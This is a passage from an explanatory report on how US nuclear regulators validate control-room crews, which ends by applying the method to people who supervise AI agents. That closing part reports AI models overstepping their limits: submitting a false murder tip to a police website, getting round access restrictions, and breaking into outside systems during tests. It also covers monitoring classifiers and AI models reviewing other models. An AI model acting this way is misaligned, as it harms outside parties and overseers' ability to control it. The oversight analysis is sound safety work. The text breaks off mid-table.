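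A margin of error matters because a count of passes doesn't show how close each crew came to the limit. Suppose four crews using design A isolate the steam generator in 18, 20, 22 and 24 minutes, and four using design B take 30, 32, 33 and 34. If the limit is 35 minutes, all four crews pass with each design, which by the formula rules out only failure rates above 53%.

If crews' times follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the applicant can use a standard method to calculate, with 95% confidence, a time within which at least 95% of crews would finish. For four results, that time is the average plus 5.14 standard deviations.

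| Design | Average | Standard deviation | Time within which at least 95% of crews should finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21.0 minutes | 2.6 minutes | 34.3 minutes |
| B | 32.3 minutes | 1.7 minutes | 41.0 minutes |

Design A's four crews support a claim that would require 59 crews if the applicant recorded only passes and failures. The claim's weakness is its assumption about how crew times are distributed. Most crews might diagnose the fault promptly while a few pursue a wrong explanation for much longer, and four results aren't enough to show whether such slow crews exist. O'Hara and colleagues accept that a validation may not produce enough data for ordinary statistical tests, in which case the applicant has to make a logical case instead.

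If operators say their workload was low, the observers agree and the crew also answered routine requests quickly, a faulty questionnaire is unlikely to explain the result. But if only three crews were tested, the result may not hold for other crews, even when all three measures agree.

The earlier elements help because checks against the task analysis or the style guide don't depend on which crews took part in the test. O'Hara and colleagues want the final safety judgement to rest on consistent findings from different methods, each with its own strengths. The NRC gives this evidence a lot of weight. It evaluated NuScale's later US460 design before the human factors design was complete, and still found reasonable assurance that the final control room would comply with the regulations.

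But these methods share inputs, so they can agree perfectly and still all miss a reading that the task analysis left out. All of them also miss some influences on how crews perform. Crews in a simulator don't have to choose between safety and producing electricity, and the test typically doesn't cover the plant's safety culture.

Together, the safeguards are probably enough to catch faults that would trouble a large share of crews, but not to show that a failure is rare. How much this matters depends on what happens when a crew fails, a question the NRC had to face when NuScale tested its control room.

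### NuScale's validation in 2018

NuScale tested the six-person crew for its 12-reactor plant in the summer of 2018. The test had 22 participants: nine formerly licensed commercial operators, eight people who had worked in commercial plants without a licence or in navy plants, and five engineers with no operating experience. They had nine weeks of classroom training and ten weeks on the simulator. The company formed three crews but planned for as few as two of them to run each scenario.

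According to the NRC's evaluation, its staff doubted that two trials would give users enough chances to find problems or give reasonable assurance about how the real plant would perform. They asked NuScale to show that the plant was unusually tolerant of human error.

About actions that operators might fail to take, NuScale argued that the plant needs very little from its operators, an argument it later used again for the three-person crew. Automatic systems would keep the plant safe for at least 72 hours after any accident it was designed to withstand. The risk assessment for rarer accidents included six control-room actions, two of which were the important ones. NuScale arranged the scenarios so that each of the three crews performed all six actions at least once.

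Wrong actions were a greater concern, because one operator could control any of the 12 reactors from the same desk and might pick the wrong one. To move a safety valve from the desk, the operator would first have to turn a separate switch for that reactor. If the mistake pushed the reactor past a safety limit, the automatic protection would override the operator. The staff accepted these arguments and so accepted the small number of trials.

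The results were mostly good. Crews performed the two important actions in no more than 28% of the time available. NuScale had set a limit of 75% for actions that help prevent core damage or a large release of radiation, to allow for slower crews. Workload was low overall and situation awareness was high. The staff saw no errors of commission, but acknowledged that such a small test was unlikely to reveal any.

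*Audit Summary Report for the Regulatory Audit of NuScale Power, LLC* (Chowdhury, 2019) describes a scenario with a pass/fail criterion that the crew declare the correct emergency action level within 15 minutes. This level is the category that determines how the plant and outside authorities respond. Both crews that ran the scenario failed to meet the criterion.

Under NuScale's plan, failing a pass/fail measure created a "priority 1" human engineering discrepancy (HED), which the company had to resolve before the validation was complete. NuScale reclassified this one as priority 2, arguing that features of the test had contributed to the failures and that the plant had stayed safe. NRC staff worried that in a more serious accident, a crew might be unable to carry out the emergency plan. They compared the safety display with the wall chart that crews used to choose the emergency level, and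 concluded that the display gave operators the information they needed. The chart was an example, since each plant would write its own. The staff ruled out both the display and the chart as significant causes and agreed that better training was the right remedy.

NuScale never tested that remedy. The staff thought this reasonable because training would be the job of the company that eventually ran the plant. They added that the two crews would know what a repeat test was about, but using new crews would have avoided this problem.

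The same formula can be applied to failures instead of passes. If both of two crews fail, the 95% lower bound on the failure rate is the square root of 0.05, or 22%. So two crews were enough to show that the problem was common in those conditions, though operators made the declaration successfully in other scenarios. Their failures can't show that training would fix the problem.

NuScale did retest other changes, usually by the same method that had found the fault. One retest used two operators instead of five because the other three did not need to use the altered display, and it ended once the two had used it. The NRC staff found no tendency to explain problems away and noted that the company often changed the design when it could have justified leaving it alone. Some discrepancies were still open when the audit ended, all of them priority 2 or 3.

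The test had weaknesses in other kinds of validity too:

- **System representation:** NuScale had no real plant to compare with its simulator, so it used expert judgement and its own safety analyses. It also left out many systems that have no controls or displays in the control room. As Chowdhury reports, the staff objected that such systems can still have dramatic effects on a plant, and NuScale then explained the possible impact of each omission.
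- **Performance representation:** The staff questioned the use of percentages to measure time margins. A crew that uses 75% of a four-minute limit has only one minute left. NuScale replied that very few actions had short limits, and that none of those was necessary for safe operation.
- **Test design:** Some observers had worked on the design, contrary to NUREG-0711. NuScale argued that they would recognise when the design wasn't working as intended. It added two independent observers and kept their original notes for later audit.

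The staff judged each of these acceptable and concluded that the results supported safe operation with a crew of six.

They also considered the 2016 staffing test described earlier, which had a narrower aim, to find out whether six people could handle the workload. Its time limits came from the risk assessment, and any failed scenario would have led to corrections and a retest. The crews performed the important actions satisfactorily. But NuScale had checked only the parts of the interface that those scenarios needed, and the participants had much less training than those in 2018.

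Even if the two crews from 2016 and the three from 2018 count as five independent successes, the upper bound on the failure rate for an important action is 45%. The NRC's decision was still reasonable because the plant hardly depends on those actions. Five successes would be very weak support for a reactor that needed its operators to diagnose an accident within half an hour.

### Testing in stages

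A final test also finds faults late, when they are expensive to fix. Regulators and researchers working through the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, and the Halden laboratory have developed an alternative called multistage validation. The applicant runs a planned series of tests during design and treats the results as one body of evidence. The series might start with operators talking through a few scenarios with pictures of the displays, move on to a partial simulator, and finish with full crews in the complete control room.

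Mortenson and Boring make a similar case in *Performance Shaping Factors as Operator Performance Measures for Validation*, based on their work at Idaho National Laboratory. They criticize NUREG-0711 for putting much of its emphasis on the finished product and propose quick, practical studies with operators throughout the design process.

One example is a study for Duke Energy's Robinson plant, which was replacing its turbine controls. On the first day, a crew ran four scenarios on a simulator with the existing controls: a turbine start-up, a leaking steam generator tube, a rapid power reduction and some minor faults. On the second day, with the designers listening, the operators walked through the same scenarios using still pictures of the new screens and said what they would check and do.

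A study like this can reveal a missing reading or a confusing layout before anyone has written the software. It can't show whether a crew would act in time, because the screens on the second day didn't respond. The operators also already knew the scenarios and were talking to the people whose work they were judging. These conditions suit a design workshop but would be serious faults in a validation.

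O'Hara and colleagues separate development tests, which settle particular design questions, from validation, which tests whether people can operate the whole system. Their main argument for keeping a final independent test is that performance depends on how the parts work together. An alarm system and a set of computerised procedures might each work well alone, yet divide an operator's attention when a crew uses both.

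Testing in stages doesn't remove the statistical limit either. Passes from different stages can be combined only if the design, the scenario and the criteria stayed the same throughout. In that case, eight crews passing at each of three stages would count as 24 successes and lower the bound from 31% to 12%. But the purpose of early tests is to change the design, and passes from before a substantial change can't be counted as passes for the new design.

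Each stage also leaves fewer operators available for the final test, because people who took part in an earlier stage shouldn't be in it. NuScale's 2018 test included one person who had taken part in its 2016 test, which the NRC staff accepted because the earlier test had been short and limited.

It is probably best for an applicant to use early tests to find faults and to save the hardest scenarios for the final test. Once it has fixed the obvious problems, it can test its few independent crews under the conditions in which they are most likely to fail.

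Testing in stages matters most at operating plants that are modernising. According to Mortenson and Boring, US utilities are likely to replace one system at a time during planned shutdowns, leaving a mix of old gauges and new screens in the meantime. If the only full test came after the last replacement, operators might already have spent years running the reactor with combinations of equipment that no crew had tried in a simulator.

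## Keeping the result valid, and fitting the review to smaller plants

A crew test supports a conclusion about one design, used by people with particular training. But builders may install something slightly different, engineers later replace equipment, and experienced operators retire. The last two elements of NUREG-0711 deal with these changes. The applicant checks that the finished plant matches the design that passed the test (design implementation) and that people can still do what the test crews did (human performance monitoring).

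### Checking the plant as built

The applicant compares the installed interface, the procedures and the training material with the design documents, and corrects or justifies every difference. In the invented tube-rupture test, the applicant added a screen that shows the water levels in all four steam generators. Because a simulator can easily receive an update that the plant doesn't, the applicant now has to confirm that the plant's computers run the software version with that screen and that the control room has the revised procedure.

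Crew tests may not have covered some parts of the plant. For example, each site may need its own displays for cooling water from a river or the sea. The applicant has to evaluate these by a suitable method. The applicant also confirms that it has dealt with every issue in its tracking system, and describes how the programme addressed each important human action. The NRC expects the applicant to state in the results summary report that the plant conforms to the validated design. Comparing the plant with documents can still miss an undocumented difference, such as glare from a light that the simulator room didn't have.

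### Monitoring performance over the years

The monitoring programme starts when the operators first load fuel. The NRC wants enough evidence that operators have kept their skills, that later changes haven't interfered with those skills, and that crews can still perform the important human actions in time. It doesn't expect the plant to repeat the full validation periodically. A plant can get much of this evidence from the simulator sessions it already runs for training. It should monitor the most important actions most closely and find any decline before it affects safety.

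Suppose the plant's five crews practise a tube rupture every year, with the same 35-minute limit for isolating the steam generator.

| Year | Average time | Slowest crew |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 minutes | 28 minutes |
| 2 | 26 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 3 | 28 minutes | 32 minutes |
| 4 | 30 minutes | 34 minutes |

Counting only passes and failures would hide the upward trend in the averages, because every crew passed in all four years. If the trend continues, the slowest crew will miss the limit in year 5. If nothing had changed and the averages varied at random, they would rise every year only about 4% of the time (1 of 24 possible orders).

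Under the programme, the plant must also look for the cause and decide whether it affects other tasks. The cause might be a revised procedure with added steps, which the plant can shorten. But if the newer operators are slower at diagnosis because they never ran an older plant by hand, they may be slower in other accidents too, and the plant needs to change its training.

Training results have limits because crews who practise the same accident every year learn to expect it. Real accidents are too rare to show a trend, so the NRC accepts the closest information available.

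The applicant submits a plan for monitoring but no results report, because the NRC relies on routine inspections to check the programme once the plant is running. The strength of this last element therefore depends partly on how much the agency inspects. The NRC (2026) adopted a leaner, more risk-focused inspection programme in March, citing sustained good performance by the industry and advances in technology.

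### Upgrading an operating control room

A plant that replaces old equipment has to choose how much to change at once. The NRC compares several approaches:

| Approach | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Many small changes | Little disruption to the plant | Equipment from different projects works in different ways, and each change may get too little training |
| One large change during a single shutdown | No interim layout to analyse or train for | Operators have to learn a very different way of working all at once |
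| Large changes over several shutdowns | Staff can learn on less critical systems first | Between shutdowns, operators run the plant with a mixture of old and new equipment |

When a control room is changed in small steps, nobody may review the room as a whole. Each project can have a good reason for adding its own screen, but after ten projects the operators may have three ways to start the same pump. The NRC therefore wants every small change to meet a clear operational need and follow a common standard. For example, an alert from a minor new system shouldn't distract operators from a more important alarm.

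An interim layout may last for a whole refuelling cycle, so the applicant has to update the risk assessment, check the accident analyses and operating limits, and do a task analysis for each layout. Operators also need temporary procedures and training. If the layout affects tasks that matter enough for risk, the applicant should test it with crews. A project spread over three shutdowns creates two interim layouts and a final one, which can triple some of this work.

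Duke Energy's replacement of the turbine controls at its Robinson plant illustrates the problem. One scenario in the study described earlier was a leaking steam generator tube. If the plant replaced only the turbine controls, operators would presumably reduce power from the new screens while following the leak on the old gauges. The NRC doesn't want people to split an important task between old and new equipment, but a plant that replaces one system at a time can hardly avoid this. The applicant would have to move some readings to the new screens early or show that crews can manage with both.

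Some plants leave the old equipment working beside the new. This provides a backup, and research has found that people under stress often prefer equipment they know. But the two sets may show different values for the same measurement, and crew members may disagree about which to trust. If both sets can control the same pump, the plant may need a switch that selects which set controls it.

Other plants install the new screens before connecting them so that operators can get used to them. The NRC wants these screens clearly marked as not yet working, since somebody might otherwise try to use one in an emergency.

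Someone still has to monitor the fuel during installation. Before restarting, the plant must finish training its operators and maintenance staff. During the first weeks of operation, the plant checks for old habits that no longer suit the equipment and for trouble coordinating tasks between old and new controls.

### Grading changes by risk

NRC staff don't review every upgrade, because many plant changes don't need NRC approval in advance under 10 CFR 50.59. The NRC does a human factors review when a change could be significant for safety and affects people's roles or tasks, or the order, timing or workload of their actions. The standard example is having operators do something that used to happen automatically.

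Reviewers then use NUREG-1764 to decide how closely to examine each changed action. Suppose a plant has a core damage frequency of 4 × 10⁻⁶ a year and an upgrade changes three actions. With the approximate boundaries given earlier, of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵ a year, the chart for risk achievement worth might sort them as follows:

| Changed action | Core damage frequency if it always fails | Level | Review |
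|---|---|---|---|
| Start a backup pump by hand, because the upgrade removes the automatic start | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | I | Most elements of NUREG-0711 |
| Isolate a leaking steam generator from a new screen | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | II | A lighter review |
| Switch a room fan to its backup | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | III | Usually a check that the level is right |

The reviewer could still move the steam generator action up to Level I because the screen is new to the crew.

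A reviewer who grades the actions one at a time can easily miss an overlap between them. One operator might have to do all three in the same ten minutes, and the unimportant fan task could then delay the important pump task. The reviewer should therefore look at the whole job before dismissing the Level III action. Morrow and Hughes Green, the NRC specialists quoted earlier, say the agency is updating its guidance for changed human actions.

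### What Part 53 requires

For a new plant, the depth of the review depends partly on which regulations the applicant chooses. One option is Part 53, and the eCFR's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026) contains its final text.

Part 53's main human factors requirement, section 53.730(a), is broader than the one adopted after Three Mile Island. The older rule calls for state-of-the-art human factors principles in the control room, while Part 53 applies them wherever people are expected to support safety or emergency response. This could include a maintenance area or a control centre in another town.

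An applicant for an operating licence or combined licence must also provide:

- a concept of operations, which describes the plant's goals, the roles of people and automation, and how staff will handle normal work, emergencies, maintenance and tests
- an analysis of the safety functions, and an account of which ones depend on people, automation, other equipment or natural processes
- a programme for learning from operating experience
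- a staffing plan, as described earlier.

The interface requirements keep the three features described earlier that the NRC introduced after Three Mile Island. Even at a plant that needs no operator action in an accident, operators must be able to receive plant data, send out staff and carry out their part of the emergency plan.

Part 53 therefore makes some activities from NUREG-0711 legally binding for the first time, but it doesn't require all twelve elements. In *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (DRO-ISG-2023-03), the NRC tells its reviewers that applicants don't have to do the activities the guide lists. The reviewer has to work out which of them matter for each plant.

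### Building a scaled review

The NRC finished this guidance in March 2026. Reviewers start learning about the design in meetings before the company applies, then write most of the review plan while they check whether the application is complete. They follow five steps:

1. Characterise the plant. The reviewer collects the facts that matter for people's work, including the concept of operations, the safety analyses, the important human actions and the applicant's human factors activities.
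2. Choose targets. These are features of the design or its operation that deserve attention because of their risk, their importance for safety or the lack of experience with them.
3. Choose activities. For each target, the reviewer selects the applicant's most relevant work, such as a task analysis or a crew test.
4. Set the standards. If the applicant used a standard that the NRC has endorsed, the reviewer checks how well it did so. Otherwise, the reviewer has to judge the standard as well.
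5. Assemble the plan, with methods, staff and a schedule.

If the applicant wants an exemption from a requirement, the review plan must cover it. For an operating or combined licence under Part 53, the plan should also cover the allocation of functions, the staffing plan and how the applicant identified important human actions, unless the underlying requirements don't apply. An applicant that found no important human actions must still show that its method for finding them was sound.

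The NRC's 2024 draft limited the method to Part 53 applications, so reviewers of small or unusual reactors under the older rules had to consult other guidance. The final version lets reviewers use the method for those applications too. The method probably makes little difference for a conventional large reactor. In an early draft, the NRC staff expected the scaled plan for such a plant to look much like an ordinary Chapter 18 review.

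### A reactor that needs no operator action

Suppose a company designs a small reactor to heat a factory. One operator watches it from a control centre 50 kilometres away. If the reactor gets too hot, springs push in the control rods. Air then flows through two ducts and carries away the remaining heat without any pumps. Once a month, a technician visits, covers the ducts and inspects them.

The company says that the reactor stays safe if nobody does anything, so it wants the NRC to classify it as a self-reliant-mitigation facility. A reviewer might draw up this plan:

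| Target | Reason | Work to review | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim that safety needs no human action | The lighter review depends on it | Function allocation and the search for important actions | Part 53 and the relevant criteria in NUREG-0711 |
| The monthly inspection | A technician could leave the covers on | Task analysis | NUREG-0711 |
| Shutdown from the control centre | The data link could fail | Interface design, and a test with the link cut | NUREG-0700 |
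| One operator on duty | Someone must always be responsible for the plant | Staffing plan | The NRC's staffing guidance |

The inspection is the most serious problem. If the technician forgets to remove the covers after one inspection in 1,000, and nobody notices until the next visit, the ducts would be blocked 0.1% of the time. Mechanical faults block them only 0.001% of the time, so if the company's engineers considered only those faults, they would underestimate the chance of losing the cooling by a factor of about 100.

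This could disqualify the reactor, because one of the eCFR's five criteria is that credible human errors can't disable the safety features. The regulation accepts a fix that relies on either an inherent characteristic, such as a mesh cover that lets enough air through even when left on, or engineered protection, such as a latch that releases the cover when the duct gets hot. Reminding the technician in the procedure to remove the covers probably wouldn't be enough. If the company can't solve the problem, the reactor falls into the other class, and its operators need individual licences.

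Once the company has fixed the covers, the reviewer could reasonably skip a full crew validation, since the operator's performance would have little effect on public safety. The test of the shutdown control would take a fraction of the time. But the reviewer found the problem by looking at maintenance, and might have missed it if they had concentrated on the operator's screens.

### Executive Order 14300

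On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directs the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations and guidance. As of December 2026, the order's main reactor licensing rules are proposals. NRC staff still review human factors for large reactors under the 2016 edition of Chapter 18 and Revision 3 of NUREG-0711. The January 2026 edition of NUREG-0700 refers reviewers to Revision 3 for the detailed procedures.

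Three major provisions of the NRC's July 2026 proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, could affect Chapter 18 reviews.

One would let plants use calculated risk to show that a change under 10 CFR 50.59 causes no more than a minimal increase in the likelihood of an accident or equipment failure. More changes might then go ahead without NRC approval. When a change affects people, the calculation may depend on human error probabilities, which analysts often disagree about. For the action in the earlier section on risk, increasing the error probability from 0.01 to 0.02 would raise the core damage frequency by 3%. Increasing it to 0.1 would raise the frequency by 27%, and a plant could get either result from a reasonable-looking analysis.

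Another provision would let applicants propose their own risk-informed or performance-based criteria in place of prescriptive requirements, without an exemption. The provision might cover some of the features required after Three Mile Island, though the NRC's summary doesn't mention them.

The third would set thresholds for when the NRC can demand changes to a reactor's design during construction and operation. The executive order calls for these thresholds to be "stringent" once construction is under way. Applicants often finish their human factors work late, so the thresholds could make it harder for the NRC to insist on a redesign if a crew test goes badly. The applicant would still have to meet the acceptance criteria in its licence.

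Other rules are pending. The second package, proposed in September, was due to amend Part 55, on operators' licences, according to the Health Physics Society's *NRC Proposed Rules and HPS Section Assignments* (2026). The NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) proposes a separate framework, Part 57, for very small reactors. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's timeline gives January 2027 for the final version. It also lists a rule planned for 30 September 2026, "Rescission of Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Functions", which concerns the committee that wanted NuScale to keep an independent engineer during its first start-up.

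### Is the full model too heavy?

The industry's best example of the effort required is NuScale's first validation. Training the participants took 418 person-weeks, or about eight years of one person's time, for a plant with only two important human actions. The NRC accepts the industry's general argument. It developed NUREG-0711 for large water-cooled reactors and now thinks that reviewers who apply it unchanged to smaller ones may do more work than the risk justifies and pay too little attention to what is new about them.

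The wider argument is that slow regulation keeps useful reactors from being built. NRC chairman Ho Nieh said the agency's regulations "have not kept pace with new technologies and our energy needs" (*A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*, Nuclear News, 2026). The NRC estimates that the July proposal would save the agency and the industry $1.86 billion. But that figure covers the whole package, from siting to fuel, so it isn't evidence that human factors reviews cost too much. NuScale's test, though expensive, also found faults that led to design changes.

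Those who want more scrutiny point out that novel plants give people unfamiliar jobs. Morrow and Hughes Green expect operators to have long quiet periods followed by sudden, demanding work, and to lose skills they rarely use. Remote operators can't hear or feel the equipment, and may lose their data link. If a vendor and a plant's owner share responsibility, people may hesitate or give conflicting orders. New companies may have little experience running reactors. The evidence comes mostly from existing plants and from aviation, shipping and spaceflight, because hardly anyone has run a commercial reactor in these ways.

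The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) wants the NRC to keep at least section 50.34(f), Chapter 18 and the rules on operators' licences and fitness for duty. Miranda McGuire of the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a pro-nuclear group, also writes that the NRC must keep "guardrails" as it becomes more efficient.

The NRC's scaled method can accommodate both arguments, because a reviewer can choose a feature for its novelty as well as its risk. But reviewers could misuse the method by using it only to remove work. If a plant really needs nothing from its operators, a long study of their screens adds little to safety. Reviewers would do better to use the time saved to test whether the plant can do without operator action, especially for maintenance and other work outside the control room.

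Small reactors also make such mistakes easier to repeat. If a vendor sold 50 copies of the factory reactor with its original covers, technicians would do 600 inspections a year across all 50. If they left the covers on in one of every 1,000 inspections, it would happen about every 20 months.

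## What the same review would ask about people who supervise AI systems

Companies now run AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running programs or filling in web forms. An AI overseer is a person whose job is to supervise, approve, correct or stop an AI system in use. Like reactor operators, AI overseers are paid to watch automation and step in when it goes wrong. The rules for their job are far less detailed than NUREG-0711, but much of the NRC's method could apply to it.

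The author wrote the criteria labelled "draft" below in the form of the NRC's criteria. No regulator has issued them, and their numbers are invented.

### Three groups of overseers

| Group | Example | Who selects and trains them | How much of the NRC's review could apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer staff | An engineer who handles alerts about the company's own agents | The developer, which also builds their displays | Almost all of it |
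| Staff of an organisation that deploys AI | A bank employee who checks an AI system's loan decisions | The deployer, often using displays that the developer built | Most of it, divided between the two companies |
| Ordinary users | Someone who asks an agent to book a flight | Nobody | Mainly interface design and testing |

Of the people who supervise AI systems, the developer's own staff are the most like a control-room crew. One company decides what the agents may do, how many people watch them and what those people see, so a reviewer can hold it responsible for the whole job. Review is harder when responsibility is divided, but the NRC is familiar with this, since a reactor vendor may design a control room years before a utility hires anyone to work in it.

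Ordinary users are different because nobody can require them to be qualified or stop them from approving requests while distracted. A reviewer should therefore not count a user's attention as a safeguard. The developer would have to show that its product is acceptably safe even if the user approves everything, much as a reactor designed not to depend on its operators has to be safe without them.

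The word "operator" can cause confusion. In NRC documents it means a person at the controls. In EU law on AI it means a regulated business, such as the company that supplies a system or the organisation that uses it. Anthropic uses it for businesses that build products on its Claude models, and OpenAI released an agent called Operator in 2025. A rule that "the operator must be able to intervene" could therefore refer to a person or a company, or be misread as referring to the AI system.

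### What EU law requires in December 2026

The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, has two articles on supervising AI systems. Article 14 requires companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can understand each system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, override its output and stop it. The design must also help people stay aware that they may trust the system too much. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisations must also monitor the systems and keep their logs.

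Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both until 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because they are used in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, and until 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products, such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the date that applies to it is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, but suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

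One duty that does apply originally required companies to ensure that staff who worked with AI understood it well enough. Companies now only have to take measures to support that understanding, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. A company could meet this duty with a short course, whereas the NRC expects trainers to define what each person must be able to do and then check that they can do it.

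Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) describes the duties in Article 26 as a natural extension of existing data protection and employment law, so some deployers may already have part of what they need to comply.

Articles 14 and 26 are about as general as the NRC's one-sentence requirement for state-of-the-art human factors principles. The EU plans to fill in the details with technical standards and guidelines, as the NRC did with NUREG-0711. The standards are late, which is one reason the EU gives for changing the dates.

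A developer's own coding or research agents would usually fall outside the uses the law classes as high-risk. These articles therefore probably have the least effect on the people who oversee those agents, even though those people are the easiest overseers to review like a control-room crew.

### Operating experience

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms. In the tip, the model wrote that it had seen someone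 "matching the description", although the page contained no description of the killer.

According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who didn't know about it until Anthropic told them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) dates that notification to 7 October. That was 81 days after the tip, though The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) gives the delay as two months. The 81 days include both the time Anthropic took to discover the tip and the time it took to report it. A reviewer would want separate figures for these, because shortening the first requires better monitoring and shortening the second requires a better reporting procedure.

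Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action:

- running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting round a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to avoid limits on a tool for fetching web pages.

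Some of the cases involved US government websites. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and explained most of the cases as "persistence", in which the model works around a restriction instead of stopping. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic also cut live web access for internal evaluations.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four earlier, more serious incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the four by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model read, wrote and did. The search missed a set of transcripts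 containing the fourth incident, which had happened in January. Anthropic discovered the omission in August while collecting transcripts to share with an outside evaluator.

A reviewer could turn this experience into two criteria:

| Draft criterion | Evidence that would satisfy it |
|---|---|
| For every unintended action that affects anyone outside the company, the company should record when it happened, when staff discovered it and when they told those affected. Staff should tell them within 72 hours of discovery. | A log with all three dates, and the messages sent |
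| The company should search the records of every run that could have reached an outside system, and show that the search would find the kinds of action it is looking for. | A list of all such runs, and the results of a search on records in which testers have hidden known cases |

The second criterion addresses the missing transcripts. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. That result is reassuring about break-ins but is weaker evidence about milder actions such as a false tip.

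The NRC would also expect a company to learn from an AI agent's predecessors, including earlier models, the tools they used and other companies' agents. All four security incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, so a reviewer would ask whether that partner's other tests had the same fault, just as an applicant checks a designer's other displays after finding a mistake in one.

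Companies have begun to publish the necessary material. Anthropic publishes a report with each new model and a risk report every three to six months, and now plans more frequent reports on particular behaviours. According to Fortune, OpenAI disclosed six cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour in September. However, these companies decide what to publish and can leave out what they consider minor. An NRC applicant has similar freedom, but NRC staff can inspect its full tracking system.

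### Functions and levels of automation

An applicant can list a reactor's functions because the plant has only a few purposes. The developer of a general-purpose AI model can't name every task in advance, since the same model might write software for one customer and answer patients' questions for another. This is probably the weakest point in the comparison with a control room, because the NRC's later analyses all start from the list of functions.

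A company could instead list the tools that it gives an agent. An agent without web access can't submit a web form, whatever its task. For each tool, the company can list the types of action that the tool allows and choose one of the NRC's five levels of automation for each. The levels might apply to web forms like this:

| Level | Who submits the form |
|---|---|
| Manual control | A person fills in the form and submits it |
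| Shared operation | The agent drafts the answers, and a person submits them |
| Operation by consent | The agent prepares the form and submits it after a person approves |
| Operation by exception | The agent submits most forms itself, but hands any form addressed to a public authority to a person |
| Fully automatic | The agent submits any form without asking |

In the Philadelphia case, the model was in effect fully automatic for any form that its instructions didn't prohibit. If Anthropic had listed "submit a form" as a type of action, someone would have had to choose a level of automation for it. The types also have to be narrow, because a search box is a form too, and an overseer who had to approve every search would soon stop reading the requests.

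Even a careful list will have gaps, since an agent with a web browser or a command line can do almost anything that a person at a computer can. The criteria therefore have to cover unlisted actions:

| Draft criterion | Evidence that would satisfy it |
|---|---|
| The company should assign a level of automation to each type of action that an agent's tools allow, and give the reason. An agent should need a person's approval for any action outside the list. | The list, and a trial in which an agent attempts unlisted actions |
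| The company should state which limits on an agent its software enforces and which exist only as instructions to the model. It should not rely on an instruction alone to prevent serious harm. | A test program that tries to break each enforced limit and fails |

The second criterion resembles the NRC's warning to applicants who modify plants not to rely too heavily on "programmatic activities", such as training and procedures, to compensate for weaknesses in the design. An instruction to an AI model is a similar kind of protection, and possibly a weaker one, because a model trained to complete tasks may find a way around a limit, whereas a feedwater controller that reaches its limit stays there.

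Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a safeguard the company has already automated, a program called a classifier that sorts actions into acceptable and suspicious ones. If an agent tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Giving this job to a program is sensible by the NRC's standards, because an agent can act faster than a person could read about its actions. A reviewer would still ask what the person should do after the alert, and how anyone would notice if the classifier stopped working.

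People also can't do the first round of reviewing at this scale. In its wider search, Anthropic used an automatic scan to pick out 9.2 million transcripts and then had Claude review them. If people spent 2 minutes on each, the work would take about 307,000 hours, or a year for roughly 170 people. But a Claude model that reviews other Claude models might share their blind spots, much as one software fault can disable several of a reactor's safety channels. To reduce that risk, a company could use another developer's model to do some of the reviewing and have people check a random sample of the transcripts that both models passed.

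### Important human actions

The NRC identifies important human actions in two ways, and only one of them works for AI. The other requires a risk model, and nobody has an accepted one that estimates how often AI agents cause serious harm, so an analyst can't calculate a risk achievement worth for an overseer's decision.

Test results can't fill the gap yet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%) in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. But the institute was testing the model's hacking ability with internet access on and the usual security safeguards off. The result can't be used to estimate the failure rate in an accounting department, which could be thousands of times lower.

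Reviewers can still take the other route and list the actions the safety case relies on. If an AI company tells the public or its own managers that a person reviews certain alerts, it is relying on that person to do so.

| Draft criterion | Evidence that would satisfy it |
|---|---|
| The company should list every action by an overseer on which any of its safety claims depends. | A table that links each claim to an action and a job |
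| For each action, the company should state the worst likely result if nobody acts, whether anyone could undo it, and which other safeguards would still work. It should treat the action as important if the result would be serious and no independent safeguard would prevent it. | A written analysis by people who didn't design the safeguards |

Three invented examples show how the second criterion would sort actions:

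| Overseer's action | If the overseer fails | Remaining safeguard | Important? |
|---|---|---|---|
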